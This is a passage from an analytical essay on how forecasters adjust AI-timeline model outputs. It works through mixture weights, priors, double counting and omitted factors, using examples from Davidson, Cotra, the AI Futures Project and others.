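A shift makes sense if the forecaster is sure the model leaves out a step of known length. It cuts the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 25% to 6%, which is too large a change to justify with a vague suspicion of error. The mixture, which gives the model a weight of 0.8, would leave that chance at 20% even if her prior put it at zero. A stretch makes sense if she expects progress at about 72% of the modeled speed. The mixture barely changes the early dates, but it raises the chance of no arrival by 2050 from 5% to 15%, and 11 of those 15 percentage points come from the prior. If she reports only that she "moved the median back 18 months", she therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

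The mixture also implies that she should trust the model less the longer the milestone takes to arrive. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the probability that the model is sound drops from 80% to 76%. If it still has not arrived by the end of 2030, the probability is 69%, and by the end of 2035 it is 50%.

In a footnote to its December 2025 announcement, AI Futures Project gives a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far, and accepts that reality is more likely to depart from the model the further the simulation runs. Using a smaller *w* for later years to reflect this can produce inconsistent results, because a cumulative probability cannot fall over time. With a weight of 0.9 for 2035 and 0.5 for 2050, the running example gives 74% by 2035 but 70% by 2050. A single weight avoids the problem, and the arithmetic still produces the decline in trust.

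Another standard way to combine two distributions gives a very different answer. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about a review of Cotra's report, mentions the Bayesian rule for two normal distributions, which averages their means and gives more weight to the narrower one. If the model is centered on 2031 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and the prior is centered on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years, the rule gives a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 3.9 years. This leaves the forecaster more certain than the model alone would. That is right if the model and the prior are sound, independent measurements of the same date, but it doesn't help a forecaster who worries that the model is broken.

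### How much weight to give the model

Ord and colleagues break the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: the chance that its background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given an adequate theory, and the chance that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, so an error that moves the median by two weeks does not make a timeline model inadequate.

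For a timeline model, the theory might be that effective compute largely determines what AI can do. The model is the particular set of equations, and the calculation is the code. If a forecaster gives these a 95%, 90% and 94% chance of being correct, the product is about 80%.

AI Futures Project's own models are a reason to doubt all of these. Its April 2025 equations ignored diminishing returns, and the code had a bug. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

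Nobody has a failure rate for timeline models, and error rates from other fields vary too much to supply one. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found error rates of around 88% in spreadsheets in everyday use. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11% of statistical results flawed, mostly through rounding and copying mistakes. Many such errors are harmless, so neither figure is an estimate of 1 − *w*. The weight is a judgment, and it matters a good deal in the running example:

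| Weight on the model | Median | Chance of no arrival by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | end of 2030 | 5% |
| 0.9 | September 2031 | 10% |
| 0.8 | mid-2032 | 15% |
| 0.7 | mid-2033 | 20% |
| 0.5 | end of 2035 | 30% |

The exact prior matters less for the median. If the forecaster lowers her prior for 2035 from 20% to 8%, the mixture for that year falls only from 68% to 66%. The prior matters much more for dates after 2050, because most of the model's rollouts put arrival before then.

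### Where the prior comes from

The running example's prior is invented. Tom Davidson made a detailed attempt to derive one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns how much effort and computing power researchers have used, and that they have not yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability she should assign to AGI being built in later years.

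Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed try, there are 64 failures, so the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. He rejects this estimate because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first try, which is absurd for AGI in 1956.

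He therefore chooses a lower starting chance, 1/*X*. In the version he favors, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). He bases *X* on broad classes of comparable events, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settles on a range of 100 to 1,000. With *X* at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%. The long wait for AGI is weak evidence against it if nobody should have expected quick success.

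Davidson also measures attempts to build AGI by researchers' working years and by growth in compute. Both measures raise the estimate because he expected both quantities to grow quickly. He weights these versions, assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and reaches a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

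A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, objects that AI research had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the approach useless. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the framework amounts to a distribution over the total time or effort AGI will take, which a reader can accept without treating research as a series of separate trials. That answers the complaint about trials, but the result still depends heavily on *X*, and he admits that choosing the comparison classes is highly subjective.

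A forecaster in 2026 should adjust Davidson's figures before putting them into the mixture, because they concern AGI, which is harder to build than an Automated Coder, and include failures only up to 2020. If the model's output assumes no deliberate slowdown, the prior has to assume the same, although the history of other technologies includes wars and funding cuts.

The prior should also reflect more knowledge than Davidson's, because a forecaster who learned that this particular model is unsound ("not *A*") would still know much more than somebody isolated since 1956. She would know, for example, that Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast (reported by Lifland and colleagues). Even if she thinks the employees exaggerated, her prior for coding automation should be well above Davidson's for AGI.

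### What Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did

In December 2025, Lifland moved his Automated Coder median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Adding the same number of years to every date would have moved the 90th percentile only to about 2064, and multiplying the time remaining by a constant factor would have moved it to about 2074. His change therefore looks more like mixing the original distribution with a prior that has a long late tail. However, he published neither the prior nor its weight, and he made part of the change to account for data bottlenecks.

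With a weight of 0.8 on the model, that prior would have to give a probability between 50% and 90% by 2085 to put the mixture's 90th percentile in that year. Davidson's 20% by 2100 is far too low, because the mixture would then reach at most 84% by 2085, even if every one of the model's rollouts had arrived by then.

Lifland had made a similar correction before. The April 2025 model's output for a Superhuman Coder was December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030. AI Futures Project later said his reasons included the chance that the model was "confused" or had a poor framework, as well as other methods that pointed to later dates. In December he said he now needed a smaller correction for unknown errors because the new model was better tested. If "2030" means the middle of that year, both corrections added about a year and a half. The second was still proportionally smaller, even with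 the allowance for data, because it lengthened the wait by about a third, compared with about 40% for the first. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project, new evidence had moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2030.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. His intuition was that an Automated Coder was at most five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model where the two conflicted. He was also nervous about relying so much on METR's time-horizon trend, and he thought caution was a reason for somewhat later dates.

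A mixture keeps the model's median only if the prior has the same median. Kokotajlo's adjustment is closer to mixing the model with a wider distribution centered on the same date, since a pull toward a much later prior like Davidson's would move the median. In the running example, a prior of 30%, 50%, 65% and 80% at the four dates would change the output to 26%, 50%, 77% and 92%.

In August 2026 he did the opposite, becoming slightly more confident than the model, after three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some reassurance about the requirement, but the three methods share other parts of the model, and an error in those parts would affect all three dates.

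Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, published his first forecast in it. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and, as Lifland and colleagues report, cut the figures to 60% and 80%. A weight of 0.8 and a prior of 20% and 40% reproduce the cut:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

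0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

This is only one possible reading. A weight of 0.5 with priors of 50% and 70% gives the same results, and so does a weight of 0.75 with priors of 30% and 50%. In any case, the weight can't have been above about 0.86, because then even a prior of zero would leave more than 60% by January 2030. The ten-point cut was also the net result of several considerations, not just unknown errors. Halstead listed reasons to expect AI sooner, such as encouraging tests of AI's research judgment and higher spending on AI infrastructure, along with the possibility that alignment problems would delay the automation of coding. If he had published a weight and a prior, readers who disagreed with him could have changed one and kept the other.

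### Whether unknown errors make dates later or earlier

Ord and colleagues show that allowing for error raises an extremely low probability and lowers an extremely high one, since almost any alternative estimate is less extreme. Timeline models often give almost no chance of arrival in the next few months and near certainty of arrival by some distant date. The same argument therefore supports putting more probability on both very early and very late arrival, as Kokotajlo's adjustment does. It does not support a later median unless the forecaster has a reason to think that the scenarios the model leaves out are slower than those it includes.

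Halstead wrote that unknown unknowns should move the median later. In explaining why, he discussed takeoff and noted that real AI research has many more steps than an idealized model. The point also applies to coding automation, because a required step missing from the equations can only delay its arrival. But the equations may also omit shortcuts that would bring it sooner, so the argument depends on which kind of omission is more common.

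The AI Futures team has found several errors in its own work that made its forecast dates too early. Some were in the April 2025 model, and Lifland and colleagues corrected another in August 2026. Their code had left out AI's existing contribution to current progress, so it underestimated how much effective compute had produced the recent rise in time horizons. The simulation then included AI's contribution to future progress, so it reached an Automated Coder too soon.

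Cotra, by contrast, underestimated growth in effective compute, which made her dates too late. These cases are too few to show whether errors generally make dates too early or too late, and the AI Futures errors are hardly independent, since most of them concern how much AI speeds up its own development. A team may also check a surprisingly early date more carefully than a late one, and so find more of the errors that make dates too early.

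How a particular model works is the better guide to adjusting its dates. If its early dates depend on AI greatly accelerating research, shifting them later is a sensible default, because that effect is hard to measure and modelers have overestimated it before. The case for this shift is much weaker when a model uses deliberately cautious inputs, as Thomas Kwa's does.

The late tail should move by more years than the early one even if errors are equally likely in both directions. If progress is twice as fast as modeled, a six-year wait shrinks by three years, but if progress is half as fast, the wait grows by six. A member of the AI Futures Project team made a similar point to a reader of its blog, saying that uncertainty spreads over more years if timelines lengthen, partly because growth in compute and staff is slower further out. This asymmetry justifies a long late tail without moving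 the median.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The (1 − *w*) part of a mixture should represent futures that the model's rollouts do not already cover, so a forecaster has to check which uncertainties the modeler has already included in the parameters before choosing *w*.

In his interview with AXRP, Lifland says he thought the time-horizon trend would probably be *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. He knew that many people disagreed, so in his original model he gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, steady exponential growth 45% and slower growth 10%. A reader who discounted the model's output because many people doubt superexponential growth would have counted their disagreement twice. But the model used a single value, 0.9, for the ratio between successive doublings, so a reader could reasonably have adjusted the output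 to allow for error in that number. The December 2025 model uses a wide range for the ratio, so it needs less of this adjustment.

But wide input ranges do not protect against a model that leaves out something important. Ord and colleagues recall Lord Kelvin's estimate, from the flow of heat, that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper figure, and no reasonable range for his inputs would have produced that age.

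Doubts can also influence a modeler's choice of parameters unintentionally. The August 2026 update admits that its authors may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose values before looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the results of a simpler model before setting his values for coding uplift. If a modeler has already lowered a parameter because the predicted date looked too early, then lowering the probability of an early date corrects for the same doubt twice.

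Some models include an explicit term for the chance that they are wrong. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) gave a 10% probability to cases that her six anchors do not cover, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in those cases. This is a mixture with a weight of 0.9 on the model and 0.1 on a prior that gives zero probability of arrival before 2100. She thought 25% would also be defensible in place of 10%, but could not see how anyone would justify 50%.

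Cotra's output of 47% by 2050 therefore corresponds to 52% if one of the anchors is right. Suppose a reader wants a total weight of 0.8 on the anchors and has a prior of 20% by 2050. Applying that weight to the 52% gives 46%. Applying it to the published 47% gives 42%, because this discounts twice for the chance that the anchors fail. Some further discount may be right, since Cotra's 10% does not cover mistakes in her growth rates or her code. Ord and colleagues explain that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but can never fully account for the chance that the argument itself is wrong.

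Cotra also corrected for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. Some of her anchors gave a noticeable probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would probably have succeeded already, or at least made a lot of money trying. She removed all the probability below 10^23 operations, roughly the amount used to train the StarCraft II-playing system AlphaStar, at a cost of about $1 million. Between 10^23 and 10^27, she reduced the cut evenly on a logarithmic scale, so 10^25 lost about half its probability. She left larger amounts alone and rescaled each distribution to add up to 100%. The cut removed about 30% of the probability from the childhood anchor and about 10% from the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of minutes. The other anchors lost less than 5%.

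A reader who lowers Cotra's early probabilities because "it would have happened by now" is therefore repeating a correction that Cotra already made. Mixing her output with Davidson's prior does not repeat it, even though his calculation also uses the absence of AGI so far. The two distributions describe separate sets of futures, and both have to start from a world without AGI.

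## Adjusting for factors the model leaves out

Forecasters usually widen a forecast to allow for unknown errors. When they can name something the model omits, they can adjust more precisely, because they can usually tell whether the omission makes the model's dates too early or too late.

Before changing a date, a forecaster needs to know what the factor is, whether it speeds up or slows progress, and which stage it affects. Something that delays the Automated Coder (AC) may have no effect on the takeoff that follows. The forecaster also needs to check whether the modeler's fitted trend already includes the factor.

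Thomas Kwa's METR note already explains much of how his model's simplifications affect its forecast. Besides assuming that AI never automates all research, he makes two other assumptions that push his 2032 date later: AI's abilities never grow faster than a steady trend implies, and extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for the tasks AI cannot do. His equations also let computing power replace labor more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which pushes the date earlier. Kwa leaves out feedback from the wider economy and does not model *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, as a separate ability. He warns that superhuman research taste could make takeoff faster than his model predicts, so he uses the model to forecast when AI automates research, not what follows. A reader who thinks he should have included research taste should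 therefore mostly keep the 2032 date and shorten their estimate of how long takeoff lasts after it.

For the AI Futures Model, the main candidates are these:

| Factor | Effect on dates | Stage | Is it already in the fitted trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of training data | Probably later | Mainly before AC | Yes, at its past severity |
| AI that speeds up chip research, chip production and the economy | Earlier | Takeoff | Mostly no |
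| Research steps that have to happen in sequence | Later | Mainly very short takeoffs | Only those that already slow research |
| Deliberate slowdown | Later | All | Mostly no |

### Data shortages and the arithmetic of a delay

The equations of the AI Futures Model implicitly make data improve in proportion to algorithms. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks data could hold progress back more or less than the equations imply. He guesses that modeling data would make timelines a bit longer, at least if companies cannot fully rely on synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training. He published only the combined effect of this correction and his allowance for unknown errors.

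The running example shows how to calculate such a correction separately. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a data shortage delays arrival by three years and a 60% chance that it causes no delay. With *F* for the model's cumulative probability, the adjusted forecast is

*H*(*y*) = 0.6 × *F*(*y*) + 0.4 × *F*(*y* − 3)

This gives a probability of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 12.5%, or 35%, by the end of 2030. The probability rises to 44% by the end of 2031 and 52% by the end of 2032, so the median falls in September 2032, about one and three-quarter years later than in the raw output.

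Adding 40% of the three-year delay, or 1.2 years, to the median gives too early a date because the raw output assigns less probability to each year after 2030. The possible delay lowers the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 by 15 percentage points, and regaining those points takes longer because probability accumulates more slowly after that date.

The other percentiles move less. The 10th moves from October 2027 to the end of April 2028, and the 90th from the end of 2045 to early 2047. The chance of no arrival by the end of 2050 rises from 5% to 6%. Mixing the same output with a pessimistic prior, with a weight of 0.8 on the model, moves the median by a similar amount but raises that chance to 15%.

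### Problems that already slow the trend

AI companies had to find data for every system in METR's time-horizon trend, so the slope of the trend already reflects how hard that was. A data shortage justifies a later date only if it gets worse relative to the rest of AI development.

In the August 2026 update, published by AI Futures Project, Halstead finds it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck for AC. This roughly means that AI systems will have the technical skill to do the coding before their judgment and motives are good enough for companies to rely on them. But he points out that these problems have already reduced coding uplift, so a forecast that extrapolates uplift should already account for them.

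A simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues illustrates the potential double counting. They subtract one from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means AI is no help, and assume that this excess grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for AC. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the extrapolation reaches AC in May 2028.

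If alignment problems have always cut the excess in half, the measured uplift of 2 already includes that loss. A constant proportional loss also doesn't change the doubling time, so the date is still May 2028. A forecaster who halves the excess again to allow for alignment counts the same loss twice and moves the date back five months.

Halstead also explains that a further correction could be right if alignment improves more slowly than technical skill and the two are strong complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Alignment would then hold uplift back more and more, and the doubling time would lengthen. For example, if the doubling time rises from five months to seven after two more doublings, AC arrives around October 2028 instead of May. To justify those extra months, the forecaster needs a reason to expect the problem to get worse, not just evidence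 that it exists.

### Moving one milestone later and another earlier

Lifland's adjusted medians in January 2026 were about 1.5 years later than his model's for AC and about 1.5 years earlier for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| | AC median | TED-AI median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's parameters | Late 2030 | About mid-2036 | More than five years |
| Lifland's stated forecast | Mid-2032 | January 2035 | Two and a half years |

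Lifland's median for AC is later than his model's, but he also cut the time between the two medians by about three years. This more than offsets the later start, so his second median is earlier than the model's.

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland expects takeoff to be faster than modeled mainly because the model includes AI speeding up software research but not hardware research, hardware production or the economy in general. These have longer lead times than software, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to switch to research that needs less computing power, which the model does not allow for. He thinks unknown errors would, on balance, make takeoff slower than modeled, just as they would delay AC, but he finds the arguments for a faster takeoff stronger.

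He also gave probabilities for the time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He raised the chance of less than one year from 26% to 30%, and the chance of less than three years from 43% to 60%. Subtracting shows where the probability went:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years | 57% | 40% |

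Of the 17 points he took from the slow takeoffs, 13 went to takeoffs of one to three years. This fits his main reason, because new chip factories would come too late to affect a takeoff that software alone completes in a few months, but they could shorten one that a lack of computing power would otherwise delay for years.

This adjustment is unlikely to double count, because the model's forecast of computing power extends growth that human engineers and investors produced, and a large AI contribution to making chips would add to that growth. The size of the adjustment is harder to defend, since nobody has yet seen AI automate hardware production on this scale. Kokotajlo also moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, but he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines and said he had "just eyeballed" the distribution he published.

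### Halstead's adjustment as an algorithm

Halstead wanted to correct for the same missing hardware research, but he also worried that the model allowed some takeoffs to finish implausibly fast. In August 2026 he wrote both corrections as rules that a computer can apply to every rollout:

1. Take the rollout's AC and TED-AI dates. The time between them is the takeoff length.
2. Draw a maximum length, with equal chances of no limit, ten years, five years and two years. If the takeoff is longer than the maximum, shorten it to the maximum.
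3. With 25% probability, apply a minimum of six months. If the takeoff is shorter than that, lengthen it to six months.
4. Add the resulting length to the AC date to get a new TED-AI date.
5. Give each rollout a weight, so that the AC dates together match Halstead's stated AC forecast, and use the weighted rollouts for the TED-AI distribution.

Suppose a rollout has a takeoff of eight years. If the computer draws no limit or a ten-year limit, the takeoff stays at eight years. If it draws a limit of five or two years, the takeoff shrinks to that limit. The takeoff therefore lasts eight years with 50% probability, five with 25% and two with 25%, an average of 5.75 years. The six-month minimum has no effect here because all three lengths exceed it.

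If a rollout has a two-month takeoff, none of the maximums affects it. The takeoff has a 75% chance of staying at two months and a 25% chance of becoming six months, for an average of three months.

The cap is arguably weaker than Halstead's own reasoning supports. He writes that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". But half of the draws leave an eight-year takeoff unchanged, and the procedure only halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years. If the model gave such takeoffs a 40% chance, the chance would still be 20% afterwards. A reader who fully accepts his argument could have the computer draw the shorter limits more often.

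The weights in the last step follow from Halstead's ten-point cuts to his model's AC probabilities. Using only three periods, and rounding the model's figure for January 2035 to 90%, gives a rough version of the weights:

| AC arrives | Model | Stated forecast | Weight per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| After January 2035 | 10% | 20% | 2 |

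A rollout with AC in 2036 therefore counts more than twice as much as one with AC in 2029. Early AC and fast takeoff tend to occur together in the model, so giving more weight to late AC dates also gives more weight to slow takeoffs. This can lengthen the typical takeoff even if the forecaster meant to change only the AC dates.

Kokotajlo was not sure that the correlation is right. Companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by the time of a late AC, and he could imagine this causing an extremely fast takeoff. A forecaster who agrees with him should choose takeoff lengths for late AC dates separately instead of reusing the ones in those rollouts.

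Like Lifland's numbers, Halstead's are guesses, but his method lets anyone with the rollouts raise the 25% to 50%, or remove the two-year limit, and see how the TED-AI date changes.

### When the modeler adds the missing factor

Halstead's six-month minimum accounts for sequential steps in AI research that an idealized model might omit. The AI Futures team had recently found that earlier versions of its model omitted one such step, the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms during takeoff.

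Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* had already discussed the problem. It examines whether AI that improves its own software could progress faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware, and covers two major obstacles: limited computing power for experiments, and the months it could take to train each new generation of AI.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added an explicit simulation of the leading AI system's training run to their model. This made the model's projected takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also let the team estimate the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, which was relevant to their work on slowing AI down.

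Once the modeler adds a factor, forecasters have to remove their own corrections for it. A forecaster who had added three months to short takeoffs for retraining should stop doing so when she switches to the August version. Halstead could keep his minimum because it covers steps that nobody has identified. The earlier omission of retraining is some evidence that such steps exist, but retraining cannot also justify a longer minimum now that the equations include it.

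### Deliberate slowdown and regulation

Government restrictions could delay AI development by more than all the technical factors the model omits combined. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China take decisive action and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so the ten-year delay illustrates how large the effect might be but not how likely it is.

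In the running example, a 20% chance of a slowdown cut the probability of AI arriving by the end of 2030 from 50% to 40%. If the slowdown lasts ten years, the probability for the end of 2035 also falls, from 80% to 64%. Both figures are correct only if a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly. But fast progress may cause a slowdown. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial reduction in pace because they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. If the whole 20% falls in futures where AI would otherwise arrive by the end of 2030, the probability for that date drops to 30%.

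A forecaster should also separate deliberate slowdowns from other obstacles that people often mention with them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth in computing power, investment and other inputs will continue to 2030. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a departure from this trend are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how AI development works, such as substantial automation of research. The AI Futures Model already includes slower future growth in computing power and a feedback loop from automated research. Adjusting its output for everything on Epoch AI's list would therefore double-count at least two items.

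Kwa's note has a similar caveat. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that growth in computing power and human labor slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources. His model already slows the growth of computing power and labor after 2029, so an adjustment for a wall would only need to cover how much worse it could be than the model assumes.

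### How stacked discounts compound

Each correction may look modest, but a forecaster who multiplies enough of them together can make almost any event seem very unlikely. Ten factors of 90% leave 35% of the original probability, and ten of 80% leave 11%.

The best-known example in AI forecasting is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They set a high bar: AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost, including physical work. They then estimated the probability of ten steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

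| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce good, cheap robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI do not derail it | 90% |
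| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

None of the ten figures is extreme, and their geometric mean is 58%. The paper presents this as a strength because the argument reaches a confident conclusion from uncertain judgments about each part.

One commenter objected that most of the steps are matters of degree, not pass-or-fail tests. A war over Taiwan would make AI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible, and unusually good algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The commenter argued for adding up such difficulties and comparing the total with the time available. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is like estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives one in 32 instead of the correct one in two.

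Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional, so they already accounted for progress on one step making the next easier. This does not address the objection that some steps may not be necessary. If AI could still arrive on time after a war, the total should not be multiplied by the conditional probability of avoiding one, however accurate that probability is.

In the running example, suppose a forecaster names five obstacles, each with an independent 30% chance of adding one year. If she mistakenly treats them as pass-or-fail tests, she multiplies the model's probability by 0.7 five times. Her probability for the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 8%, and her probability for the end of 2050 is only 16%. If she adds the delays instead, the expected total is 1.5 years, and her probabilities are 31% for the end of 2030 and 93.5% for the end of 2050. Her median moves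 to October 2032.

Another commenter questioned the conditional probabilities themselves. The estimate of the risk from war depended heavily on Taiwan's importance to chip production, but that step of the calculation already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. One author conceded that they might have relied too much on the current distribution of factories.

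The same commenter pointed out that the list includes five unexpected events that could derail AI but none that could put it back on schedule, such as an international race, an investment boom, or an expensive early AI that makes scientific breakthroughs. Giving each of these three a 5% chance of bringing AI by 2043 raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%. The commenter accepted that getting AI back on schedule may be harder than derailing it if AI would otherwise be decades late, but even unlikely events matter a great deal when the starting figure is 0.4%. An author said it was very reasonable to include them.

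Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they disagreed with the first commenter mainly about how fast AI would improve itself. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research supports the commenter on that point. The estimate does not test Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumptions about robots or wars, and their deadline is still 17 years away.

### From AI research to everything else

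The AI Futures Model covers AI research in the most detail. It converts research skill into the general ability required for TED-AI, but AI Futures Project calls this conversion "very rough". Someone could therefore accept the model's forecast for SAR and still expect TED-AI much later.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people with long timelines usually disagree at this point. An AI may become superhuman at AI research, where computers can run experiments and measure results, but still lack data from other fields. If it has to collect those data in the outside world, faster research may not help much. Tadepalli thinks METR's report gives no reason to dismiss this bottleneck, because it measured progress toward automating AI research. He finds the bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

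Sanders had made a related argument in 2023. AI learned the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and score the result very easily. He argued that self-driving cars learned more slowly than human teenagers because simulations of traffic are imperfect and feedback is hard to get. However, he also suggested that AI could get around this problem by first becoming excellent at AI research, then using that skill to learn many other tasks, and finally transferring what it had learned to jobs where practice is slow or dangerous.

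The case for a short gap depends on something like that route. Kokotajlo acknowledged in December 2025 that current AI might need far more data than humans do and might be poor at learning continuously on the job. But he expected that automated research, soon after it accelerated, would produce methods that overcome such limits. He also thought that learning from a fleet of deployed AI systems might compensate for needing more data. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

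Both sides are predicting how well research skill will transfer to other fields, and measurements of AI research alone cannot settle that. A more relevant test would be whether an AI that gets better at research also gets better in fields such as law or medicine without much new data from them.

Until there is such evidence, a forecaster can put her own probability on the bottleneck. Suppose she accepts the team's forecast but thinks there is a 50% chance that collecting outside data would add at least a year between SAR and TED-AI. In November 2026, a delay that long rules out TED-AI before 2028. She can therefore multiply the range for this date by 0.5, which lowers it from 35–65% to about 18–33%. Her SAR forecast does not change. For later dates she has to shift the distribution, as in the data example, because a one-year delay would still leave time for TED-AI to arrive.

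In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He shortened his timelines a lot after METR's report but became only moderately more confident in continued acceleration, because a shortage of computing power could still limit the speedup to several times the present pace. He also suggests that some new algorithms may emerge only when companies can train at a larger scale, in which case extra research labor could not find them on existing hardware.

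The AI Futures Model's equations already let a shortage of computing power for experiments slow research, so someone worried about that shortage has reason to lengthen takeoff only if they think the modelers made the effect too weak. Tadepalli's concern about outside data is a better reason for an adjustment, since the trends behind the model come mostly from coding and AI research.

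## Weighing other methods, other forecasters and private information

After correcting for the model's known omissions, a modeler may still have evidence that the model didn't use, such as a different date from a cruder calculation or disagreement from a colleague she respects. This evidence is hard to weigh because much of it overlaps with the model's inputs or with opinions that other people have already taken into account.

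### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks, since customers are unlikely to keep paying more for AI that only does well on tests. In its April 2026 update, AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, into the $10 billion range. The team took this as one sign that coding automation was coming sooner than it had thought.

A forecaster can estimate when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive from the leading company's current revenue, its growth rate and a guess at what it will earn once it has AC. Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year now and would earn $1 trillion with AC, a factor of 20. Reaching that takes 1.3 years if revenue grows tenfold a year, and 1.7 years if it grows sixfold. The guess about revenue at AC is very rough, but errors in it matter less when growth is fast. If the right figure were $5 trillion,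 AC would arrive only 11 months later at sixfold growth, but more than two years later if revenue merely doubled each year.

The version that Lifland and colleagues built in August 2026 links revenue to AI capability rather than to time. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. If a chip shortage halved that rate, revenue would take two years to grow tenfold instead of one, so the method can allow for a slowdown in AI progress. It does not allow for changes in profit margins or in the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers. The team also expected growth to slow soon, so its median for the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year.

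### Scaling the AI 2027 scenario by its observed pace

The team's other check compares events with the many dated predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means reality is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65.

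In the scenario, full coding automation arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32, so coding automation arrives around December 2027. Other paces give these dates:

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Months from April 2025 | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 70% | 30 | October 2027 |
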